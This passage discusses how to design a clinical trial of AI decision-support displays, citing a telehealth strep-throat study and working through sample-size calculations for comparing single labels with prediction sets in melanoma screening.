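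Accuracy alone is too narrow an outcome to measure, because a longer list may lead doctors to order more tests. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Ba Srada and colleagues describe an experiment in which 121 clinicians assessed possible strep throat in remote patients. For patients without the infection, clinicians requested a confirmatory test at an average rate of 0.30 with a familiar clinical score, but 0.45 and 0.51 with two AI displays, even though the AI's advice was always correct. The clinicians also agreed more with the AI while saying they trusted its advice less, so their trust ratings would not have predicted their decisions.

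The most important outcome, dangerous misses, would determine the trial's size. Suppose doctors fail to act on 10% of melanomas when they see one label and 5% when they see a set. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the trial would need about 430 readings of melanomas with each display. If 5% of lesions are melanomas, that means 8,600 readings per display and 34,400 across all four, or 172 doctors reading 200 lesions each. The trial would need more readings if individual doctors tend to repeat their mistakes. It could need fewer if each doctor used all four displays on different patients, in random order, though habits learned with one display might then affect the next.

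The most informative cases are those in which the set leaves out a melanoma, but even this trial would have too few of them to measure how often doctors notice the omission. With 95% coverage for melanoma, there would be only about 21 among the 430 melanoma readings. A separate experiment could include many more such sets, but it should come after the main trial, because doctors who had already seen many wrong sets would trust the sets in the main trial less.
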